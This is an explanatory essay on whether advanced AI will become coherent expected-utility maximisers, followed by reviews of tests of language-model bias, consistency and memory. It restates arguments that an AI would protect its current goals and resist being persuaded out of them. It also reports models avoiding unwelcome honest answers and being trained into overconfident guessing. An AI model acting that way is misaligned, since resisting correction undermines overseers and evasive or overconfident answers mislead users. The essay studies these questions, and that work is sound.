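- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, as long as it gets the same thing the other 70 per cent of the time.

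Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent obeys all four axioms if and only if there is a way to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. In symbols, the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X, and u(o) is its utility.

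Suppose a traveller likes Rome best, then Paris, then staying at home. We can set the utility of Rome at 1 and of home at 0. If she is indifferent between Paris for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Rome and a 30 per cent chance of home, then Paris has a utility of 0.7. These utilities determine her other choices. For example, an even chance of Rome or Paris is worth 0.85, while an 80 per cent chance of Rome with a 20 per cent chance of home is worth 0.8, so she must prefer the even chance.

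The mathematics is not in doubt. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But the axioms are assumptions about the agent, and people don't always obey them. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that break independence. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10 per cent chance of $5 million than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No set of utilities fits both choices. Taking the certain million requires

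0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0),

and taking the 10 per cent chance of $5 million requires the reverse. Allais thought both choices were reasonable, and some philosophers agree with him. So it is already a contested claim that a mind becomes more rational by obeying the axioms.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for the axioms is that breaking them loses money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a trader $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

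A sensible-looking habit can produce circular preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who chooses the more prestigious job when the difference in pay is small and the better-paid job when it is large. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more. If a corrupt dean charges him $20 a swap, three swaps return him to his original contract, $60 poorer.

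An agent that looks ahead can avoid this trap. If it knows about all three offers, it can see that once it holds B, it will pay to go back to A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it pays for the first swap and keeps C.

Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on agents with foresight. The agent again starts with A. The trader offers to leave it alone with A for $1. If it refuses, the trader will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that as well, C in exchange for A. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. Refusing B would mean getting C, and it prefers B to C, so it would take B. Refusing to pay now would mean ending up with B, and it prefers A to B even at a cost of $1, so it pays. Yet it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. The agent pays because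 it foresees the later trades, so only its circular preferences are to blame for the loss.

### Dutch books

Beliefs can lose people money in a similar way. Suppose someone thinks rain and a dry day each have a 60 per cent chance of happening tomorrow. Given those beliefs, $6 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and also for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. If they buy both tickets from a bookmaker for a total of $12, exactly one will pay out, so they lose $2 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

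If the chances add up to less than 100 per cent, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. The forecaster from earlier who gave 10 per cent for rain and 80 per cent for dry weather would sell the pair for $9 and pay out $10. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but only against them. A related result extends this to people who respond to evidence by any rule other than Bayes' rule.

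The other forecaster in that example, who put the chance of rain at 90 per cent, was coherent, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her. But if she pays $9 for a ticket on rain and it doesn't rain, she loses $9, while the incoherent forecaster loses only $1 on the pair of tickets.

### Machines that repair themselves

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used these arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and act on them rationally, unless their designers act to prevent it.

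In a talk on the same paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained how this would happen. Whatever a machine's goal is, a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards, so the machine has a reason to improve itself. Circular preferences are one weakness it could fix. A system that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive around wasting time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards. Market competitors or rival species push agents to lose such weaknesses, but only the ones those rivals are currently exploiting. A machine that can examine its own structure could look for all its possible weaknesses, and he thought it would then remove them "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". At the limit of this process, it would maximise expected utility.

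Bostrom's list of machine advantages, which AI Impacts reproduces, helps explain why a machine might manage this when people don't. A computer is fast enough to follow very long chains of steps, whereas by Bostrom's estimate anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence. A mind that could hold more in memory at once might grasp relationships that people can only work through slowly. An engineer can also change one setting in a program and see what happens, which is far harder with living tissue. Unlike a child, a new copy of a program starts with everything the original knew, and copies could even pool their memories every hour.

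With these abilities, a machine could copy itself, change how one copy uses base rates, give both copies ten thousand problems and keep whichever did better, which no person can do. But to tell which copy did better, it would need to know the right answers. These are easy to find in chess and arithmetic, but much harder to find for questions such as whether a policy would prevent a war.

### Avoiding losses without ranking everything

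The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem connects losing money with expected utility in the way Omohundro needs. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about exploitation. The Dutch book results are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Money pumps are supposed to fill the gap, but they are arguments whose assumptions may be false.

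Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but she may well still be unable to choose. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so it does not maximise any expected utility.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. The woman starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But her preferences didn't force her to make either swap, and she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she keeps the album after the first swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar she gave up. Since she doesn't prefer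 the egg to the album, the policy never requires her to act against a preference. Thornley proves that this holds generally for agents that know which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and have transitive strict preferences.

In his money pumps, Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. If a woman holds the album and could have the egg, her options are the same whatever she gave up yesterday, so on his view yesterday's offer shouldn't affect her choice. He also argues that people who try to escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems. That objection works well against someone who sticks to a plan against her own preferences, but it is weaker here because the woman has no preference to override. An engineer could still build a machine that follows Thornley's policy, even if philosophers rejected the policy.

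The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to model how machines behave. An agent that remembers everything it has turned down may, after enough choices, look to an observer as if it had ranked all its options.

Even then, as Gustafsson acknowledges, there is no money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates the axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, or any smaller one. That is odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent lowers its risk each time it pays. Bales points out that a machine that gave infinite weight to infinite suffering would behave like this, and it isn't obvious that the machine would want to change.

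### Whether the repairs are worth making

Bales also doubts that a capable machine would remove every inconsistency it could. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Their board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member's preferences are consistent. Boards still vote, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the circle or because voting has other benefits. Fraudsters usually tell lies rather than look for circular preferences, and a machine with perfectly consistent preferences could still believe those lies. Learning about finance might protect it better than spending the same effort on making its preferences consistent.

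A machine that judges repairs to its preferences by those same preferences also has a reason to reject some repairs. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would spend resources to replace C with A, even though the original machine prefers C. This complicates Omohundro's argument, in which a machine improves itself to serve the goals it already has. The machine may still accept the repair if its circular preferences waste enough time and energy, but it doesn't automatically gain from becoming consistent.

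More capable minds may even be less consistent. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who observed that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do. A mind that notices more differences between options has more preferences to keep consistent. This comparison doesn't settle anything about machines, but it is a reason not to assume that consistency rises with intelligence.

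### Almost any behaviour maximises something

An observer can also describe almost any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Bales imagines a trader who starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. She seems to be the victim of a money pump, but each swap would have been worth the penny if she valued a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three. More generally, anyone can invent a utility function that gives a high value to whatever an agent did and zero to everything else.

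The prediction that advanced machines will maximise expected utility is therefore uninformative until someone limits what their utilities can depend on. Bales suggests that researchers might find such limits by studying how current systems develop, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. The prediction would then be informative, but mostly because of knowledge about particular machines rather than because of the theorem.

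We can call the fruit trader irrational only if we also assume that the time of day is not a good reason to pay for a carrot. That assumption is plausible, but it is a judgment about what is worth wanting and doesn't follow from the axioms.

### Calculations that no machine can finish

An ideal reasoner also has to calculate, and some of the calculations are too large for any computer. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms, with the probabilities that connect them. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

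The simplest method is to check every combination of facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and each further fact doubles the number. By Bostrom's figures, a microprocessor is about ten million times faster than a neuron. Since 2²³ is about 8 million, a machine with that speed advantage could handle only about 23 more facts in the same time.

Cooper's result concerns the hardest cases. Methods that use a network's structure solve many practical problems quickly. Approximation helps too, although Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate answers with guaranteed accuracy are NP-hard in general. Checking for coherence is also hard, because no known method can always tell quickly whether a list of probabilities for logically connected statements contradicts itself. Omohundro's machine therefore might not find all its inconsistencies, let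 alone remove them.

Bales sensibly replies that a machine could use a coarser picture of the world, approximate the ideal, or come close to it only in the situations it is most likely to meet. But a machine that does this is using shortcuts, as people do, so Lieder and Griffiths's question of whether a mind makes good use of limited resources applies to it too. People face the same hard problems with slower hardware, so a machine could be far from the ideal and still be much closer to it than they are.

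### What training rewards

Omohundro had in mind a machine that inspects and repairs itself. Current AI systems get most of their abilities from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system to raise its score on some measure. Training makes a system more coherent only if incoherence lowers the score.

Some measures of capability do reward coherence. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of a dry day is incoherent, because the two chances should add up to 100 per cent. Their squared errors total 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving 50 per cent to each would total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, which is better. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower squared error however things turn out. Training a system on the Brier score, which measures squared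 error, would therefore push it towards coherence.

Other measures do not have this effect. If human raters score one answer at a time, a system can give two people confident answers that contradict each other and score well on both, because no rater sees both answers. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such scoring teaches language models to guess. A model that is 30 per cent sure can expect 0.3 points if it answers and none if it admits that it doesn't know, so it scores best by sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

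Even a good measure applies only to the situations that come up in training. Bales suggests that a system may come close to maximising expected utility in similar situations but not in others.

### Intelligence and final goals

A perfectly consistent machine could still have almost any goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine might therefore have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

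Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that sand-counting machines are likely, or that it would be easy to give a machine any goal we chose.

The thesis gets support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about human suffering and still not care. But Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh them.

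The main opponents hold that reason can show some aims to be mistaken. Immanuel Kant thought reason forbids acting on a principle that one could not will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a false promise relies on people believing promises, but nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need of money lied. On Kant's view, the liar has reasoned wrongly, and a perfect reasoner would not act like that whatever it wanted.

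Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He may have no false beliefs, yet Parfit thought his preference irrational, because pain is no less bad on a Tuesday. A follower of Hume can answer that the man's only fault is inconsistency over time. On Monday he would pay to move his pain to Tuesday, and when Tuesday came he would pay to escape it. But a machine that was always indifferent to its users' pain on Tuesdays, even when Tuesday came, would not be inconsistent in this way, so anyone who thinks it is still making a mistake is relying on more than consistency.

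Bostrom replies that even if Parfit is right about rationality, the thesis is unaffected because it is only about intelligence. The man who ignores Tuesdays could still be superb at planning. The same reply works if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would act on, since a machine might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that people who warn about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. They assume general intelligence when they predict that a machine will outdo humans at everything, but only skill at finding means to a goal when they explain why it would keep a foolish one. A machine that could think about anything could presumably think about its goals. That seems right, but it could think about a goal and still keep it. Bostrom and Omohundro both point out that an agent is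 more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it normally has a reason to protect it. The sand-counter might understand every argument against counting sand and conclude that it should avoid being persuaded.

Neither Bostrom's view of rationality nor Kant and Parfit's lets us infer from a machine's great capability that its aims are good. In Bostrom's narrow sense of the word, a machine could be more rational than any human and still have terrible aims. On Kant and Parfit's view, the same machine would be irrational despite its abilities.

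### What remains to measure

These results allow for a machine that reasons far better than people do, since none of them requires a machine to neglect base rates or anchor on a random number. They also allow for a machine that proves difficult theorems but contradicts itself about the weather. Only Bales's modest prediction survives the objections. He predicts that people and machines working to make a system more capable will tend to remove the inconsistencies that harm it most, mainly in the situations it meets most often. Inconsistencies that never lower a score or lose anyone money may persist.

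The strength of this tendency depends on the system and how its developers trained it. A researcher can ask a language model for the chance of rain in one conversation and the chance of a dry day in another, and check whether the answers add up to 100 per cent. The researcher can also describe a disease programme in terms of lives saved and then in terms of deaths, and check whether the model changes its choice. No axiom determines the results of such tests, and the results for one model may not hold for the next.

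## Tests of language models for bias, consistency and memory

Researchers can give a language model the same problems that psychologists give to people, and can repeat a question hundreds of times without the model remembering earlier attempts. But explanations of the famous problems are all over the internet, so a model may have learned the answer to the Linda problem and still commit the conjunction fallacy in a story it hasn't seen. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that current commercial models no longer make the usual mistakes on the classic tests but do much worse when the same problems are disguised. Tests that use less familiar material are therefore more informative.

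### Six biases in seven models

Psychologists usually attribute biases such as anchoring to quick, intuitive judgment and expect slower reasoning to correct them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning models' biases also shrink as the models write out more intermediate steps.

Kraishan took 30 short stories about managers' decisions from an existing collection, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, confirmation bias, loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain), escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent) and availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). Each story had a plain version and one with a feature meant to trigger the bias. The model answered by choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options.

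The seven models came from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two Qwen3 models. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with one from the same family that answered immediately, which for GPT-5.1 was the same model with thinking switched off. Each model answered each version ten times at every setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The score for a story is

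s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) ÷ (n − 1),

where μ_C is the average option number in the plain version, μ_T is the average in the version with the trigger, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the human direction positive. If an anchor moves the average from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16. Zero means that the trigger had no effect, and a negative score means that it moved the model the opposite way from people.

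| Bias | Average score | Direction in the seven models | Reliable with five stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human in all seven | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite in all seven | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven | No |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven | No |
| Availability | −0.035 | Opposite in six | No |

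Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. The reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Ignoring the sign, their scores averaged 0.031 higher, with a margin of error from −0.010 to +0.074, so there may be no difference. Within each model, more thinking did not reliably reduce the size of the bias either. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring stories, but only by 0.015 on average, and the result just missed statistical significance.

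The "longer thinking" was still fairly short. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average whatever the limit, and Claude averaged 620 at most. R1 and Qwen3 often overran the lowest limit and averaged between about 1,300 and 1,600 tokens under all three. The experiment can't show what tens of thousands of tokens would do, and none of these models was among the strongest of 2026. Five stories per bias is also a small sample, which is why the result for loss aversion is not statistically reliable even though its average is the largest in the table.

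A more serious problem with the scoring is that Kraishan counts any shift as bias, on the grounds that the two versions of a story differ only in something irrelevant. But Kraishan also says that a machine choosing purely by expected value would produce the reversal seen in the loss-aversion stories. If so, a negative score on those stories is not a sign of irrationality, and a reasoning model that moved closer to expected value would wrongly look more biased. The results for single biases are more reliable. An irrelevant number still shifted every model's estimates towards it, and rewording a choice still changed every model's answers, though not in the same way as people's.

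### Beliefs, preferences and the order of options

Tests of earlier models gave different results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. One of the preference questions is like the disease problem, but with money instead of lives. Most people take the certain option when the outcomes are described as gains, and gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses.

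On the preference questions, bigger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer to four of the six, and the older Claude 2 to one. On the belief questions, their answers were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. Bini and colleagues suspect that developers passed on human tastes by training models on people's ratings, while more data and computing power helped the models to find statistical truths, but they did not test either explanation.

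The newer results don't fit this division well. Loss aversion concerns preferences, and Kraishan's models tended to depart from the human pattern. Anchoring, which distorts beliefs about quantities, persisted. Changes in training may explain the difference, but so may the choice of questions and the scoring.

Language models also favour the option listed first, a bias that is easy to miss when looking only for the classic human ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. When the models compared two items, swapping the order changed the choice in 30 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66 per cent for Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5's choice between two job applicants, for example, would often depend on which one was named first.

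Instructions meant to counter bias greatly reduced the preference for first options, but they made the models slightly worse on judgment biases such as anchoring. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried altering the models' internal computations, which is close to what Sotala hoped engineers could do with a digital mind. They recorded the numbers that Llama and Qwen compute while reading two kinds of prompt, one that encouraged a mental shortcut and one that warned against it. They then calculated how the numbers differed between the two kinds and shifted them away from the biased pattern while the model was answering.

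This cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. It hardly affected Llama's other abilities, but applying it to judgment biases in Qwen lowered that model's performance on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. Engineers can access a model's shortcuts more directly than anyone can access a person's, but they can't yet count on removing one without damaging something else.

### Where the biases come from

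An obvious explanation for human-like bias in a machine is that it learned from human writing. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models copy human behaviour even when it is plainly a poor guide. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. They also told the models that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. These choices don't reveal a liking for Tenits, because the Tenit option was worth more each time. But the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, and GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred them. The effect weakened when favouring the popular currency would have halved the expected winnings.

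The models also did not adjust for the quality of the evidence. Reading about an experiment with loss-averse participants made them about equally loss-averse whether the experiment had involved 43 people or 10,583.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models published research on loss aversion. They scored the models' own loss aversion as the weight given to a loss relative to an equal gain, so 1 means no loss aversion. GPT-4o scored 1.09 with nothing to read and 1.79 after reading the abstract of a review that put the human average at 1.96, even though the review describes the tendency as disproportionate. After reading an abstract that reported hardly any loss aversion in people, GPT-4o scored 1.04. Qwen2.5's scores moved in the same direction but much less, reaching only 1.17 after the first abstract.

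Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models, but their experiment is too weak to establish this. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so a model that answered as the participants had may just have been following instructions. The experiment also changed what the models read immediately before answering, not what they learned in training. Testing whether papers about bias make models biased would require training one model with those papers and another without them.

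Developers can also introduce biases later, when they train an existing model to be a chat assistant. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that chat models of the previous year had a stronger omission bias than people. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing over acting, even where acting would do more good. Most also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. A user who asked whether to report a colleague, and later whether to keep quiet about the colleague, might have got a "no" both times. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the chat training and concluded that it was the likely source of both biases.

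### The golden sheep

A biased model can still be very good at problems with a definite answer. Avena and colleagues point out that language models do well in high-level mathematics competitions and have contributed to mathematical research. They tested eight models, each with and without written-out reasoning, on 50 probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. The models averaged 96 per cent on the textbook exercises and 59 per cent on the other problems, on which the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84 per cent.

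One of the tempting problems is a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the disguised version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, one of which is worth more than the car because a billionaire wants it back. The contestant wants that sheep and can recognise it, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

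The contestant should now stay. If the first choice was the valuable sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it was the car, also 1/3, the host had a 1/2 chance of revealing the ordinary one. If it was the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The chance that the valuable sheep is behind the chosen door is therefore

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

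Several models answered that the contestant should switch, which is correct for the famous version. They seem to have matched the story to that version and repeated its solution. A wrong suggestion in the prompt also lowered accuracy, by about a third when it came with another model's plausible but mistaken reasoning.

Writing out the reasoning made little difference on the textbook exercises but usually helped a good deal on the problems with a tempting wrong answer. This result is more favorable to reasoning models than Kraishan's, perhaps because a model can calculate the answer to a probability problem but may not be able to do that for a manager's dilemma.

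Avena and colleagues conclude that the models are not genuine reasoners, but the scores don't support so strong a conclusion. They chose these puzzles because intuition leads people astray on them, and nobody concludes from human mistakes on such puzzles that people can't reason. The average also includes weak models that no one has to use. But a model that can do far harder mathematics scored 84 per cent on elementary problems, which shows that a model can solve difficult problems and still fail on easy ones that contain a trap.

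### Choices that fit a utility function

Researchers can also check whether a model's choices are consistent with one another without deciding which choice is right. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these events to 23 models, in both orders, and asked each model which event it would prefer.

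They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer differently each time, they assumed that the utility of each event varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit the observed choices, and the researchers check how well these predict the model's preferences.

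The predictions improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of events produced circular preferences, compared with a quarter for a model choosing at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires.

If a model always picks the first option, presenting each pair in both orders makes its two answers cancel out, and the method counts the model as indifferent. That is sensible for finding out which event a model favours, but it hides the tendency to choose by position, which was the most obvious fault in Huang and colleagues' tests.

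Consistent preferences can also be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less consistent in one respect. They came closer to hyperbolic discounting, a human pattern in which someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent with these preferences plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind when the time comes.

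### Preferences without effort

People usually work harder for a prize they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first repeated the utility fitting with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so these models were consistent too.

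They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of language models compared the two entries without being shown the outcomes.

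When the prize was an outcome the models preferred, their entries won 51.2 per cent of the time (margin of error 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, since their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when they were simply urged to make an effort. The prize did have some effect, because entries written for a harmful prize won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no prize on offer.

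So a utility function can describe a model's stated preferences without describing what the model tries to bring about. Omohundro's argument depends on a machine acting on its utilities, and fitting a utility function to stated choices does not show that it does. However, Zhou and Ackerman studied only writing tasks and did not test the most advanced models.

Preferences may matter more when a model chooses its own work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, which is a drawback in an adviser.

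More capable models had fewer circular preferences between everyday questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of circular preferences. Some of this correlation came from weak models that strongly favoured one position on the page. Without them, the correlation was −0.60 for everyday questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter is too weak to distinguish from chance among 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer to include the weak models, because a model whose choice depends on position is inconsistent whatever the reason. That is reasonable, but a user can deal with position bias by asking twice with the options in different orders, while truly circular preferences have no such easy remedy.

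The trend is compatible with Bales's prediction that developers will tend to remove the inconsistencies that do the most harm. Developers have a reason to train away a model's bias towards the first option, because it lowers scores on multiple-choice tests, but less reason to remove circular preferences among real estate and retail tasks.

### Scatter in the answers

Noise makes human professionals unreliable, and it also affects language models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times and divided their errors into squared bias and variance, as one can for human judges. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence", although it measures scatter rather than contradiction among beliefs. The share is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose answers are scattered but right on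 average.

For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, the share rose with the length of the reasoning. This was partly because harder questions need longer reasoning, but it also happened across attempts at the same question. When a model reasoned for longer than usual, its answers varied more than in its shorter attempts and were about as accurate. Giving a model a larger thinking allowance reduced the share, but this effect was much smaller.

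As the Qwen3 models got larger, scatter made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Scatter's share can rise even when scatter itself falls, so the larger models were not necessarily more erratic on the hardest questions. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, scatter is 40 per cent of its error. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has less of both, but scatter is 67 per cent of its error.

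Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI will sometimes look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For someone who wants advice, scatter is the easier fault to deal with. Combining several attempts reduced it in their tests, just as averaging reduces noise among human judges. But a person who asks only once can't see the scatter, much as an insurance customer with one quote doesn't know what another underwriter would have charged.

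### Beliefs that harden

The tests so far assess a model's final answers. In 2025 Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed the Martingale Score, which assesses how a model's belief changes while it reasons. A rational person may expect to change her mind, but she can't predict in which direction. If she thinks a bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing, but expects to be at 80 per cent after thinking it over, she should say 80 per cent now.

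The researchers record a model's probability before and after it reasons about many questions, and fit the line

change in belief = a + β × initial belief.

For an ideal reasoner β is zero, because the starting belief doesn't predict the change. If β is 0.2 and a is −0.1, a belief of 80 per cent rises to 86 and a belief of 20 per cent falls to 14, so the model's initial leaning gets stronger in both cases. He, Qiu and colleagues found positive values of β in many models and on several kinds of question, including forecasts and value judgements.

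The test can be used even when nobody knows the right answers. However, a positive β could mean only that the first answers were too cautious, in which case the reasoning improved them. The score also predicted accuracy on questions with known answers, which is evidence against this explanation. If models often use their reasoning to defend a first impression, that would help explain why Kraishan found no benefit from more reasoning.

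### Old text that gets in the way

A language model has two kinds of memory. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. It can also consult the text of the current conversation, which may be as long as a book. This text doesn't fade after 20 minutes, as Ebbinghaus's memory of syllables did, and it can contain far more than the four chunks that human working memory holds.

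But models can confuse old information with new. Psychologists call this proactive interference when it happens to people, as when someone who has changed their phone number keeps giving the old one. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Sun gave models a stream of updates to several quantities, such as a series of blood pressure readings, and asked for the latest value of each. The latest values came just before the question, so they should have been easy to find, but accuracy fell steadily each time the number of earlier updates doubled, eventually approaching zero. The models gave outdated values instead, and telling them to ignore the earlier values helped very little.

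The software company Chroma reported a related problem in *Context Rot* (2025). It found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, became less reliable as their input grew longer, even on tasks as simple as copying a list of repeated words. Both tests date from the middle of 2025, and newer models may do better.

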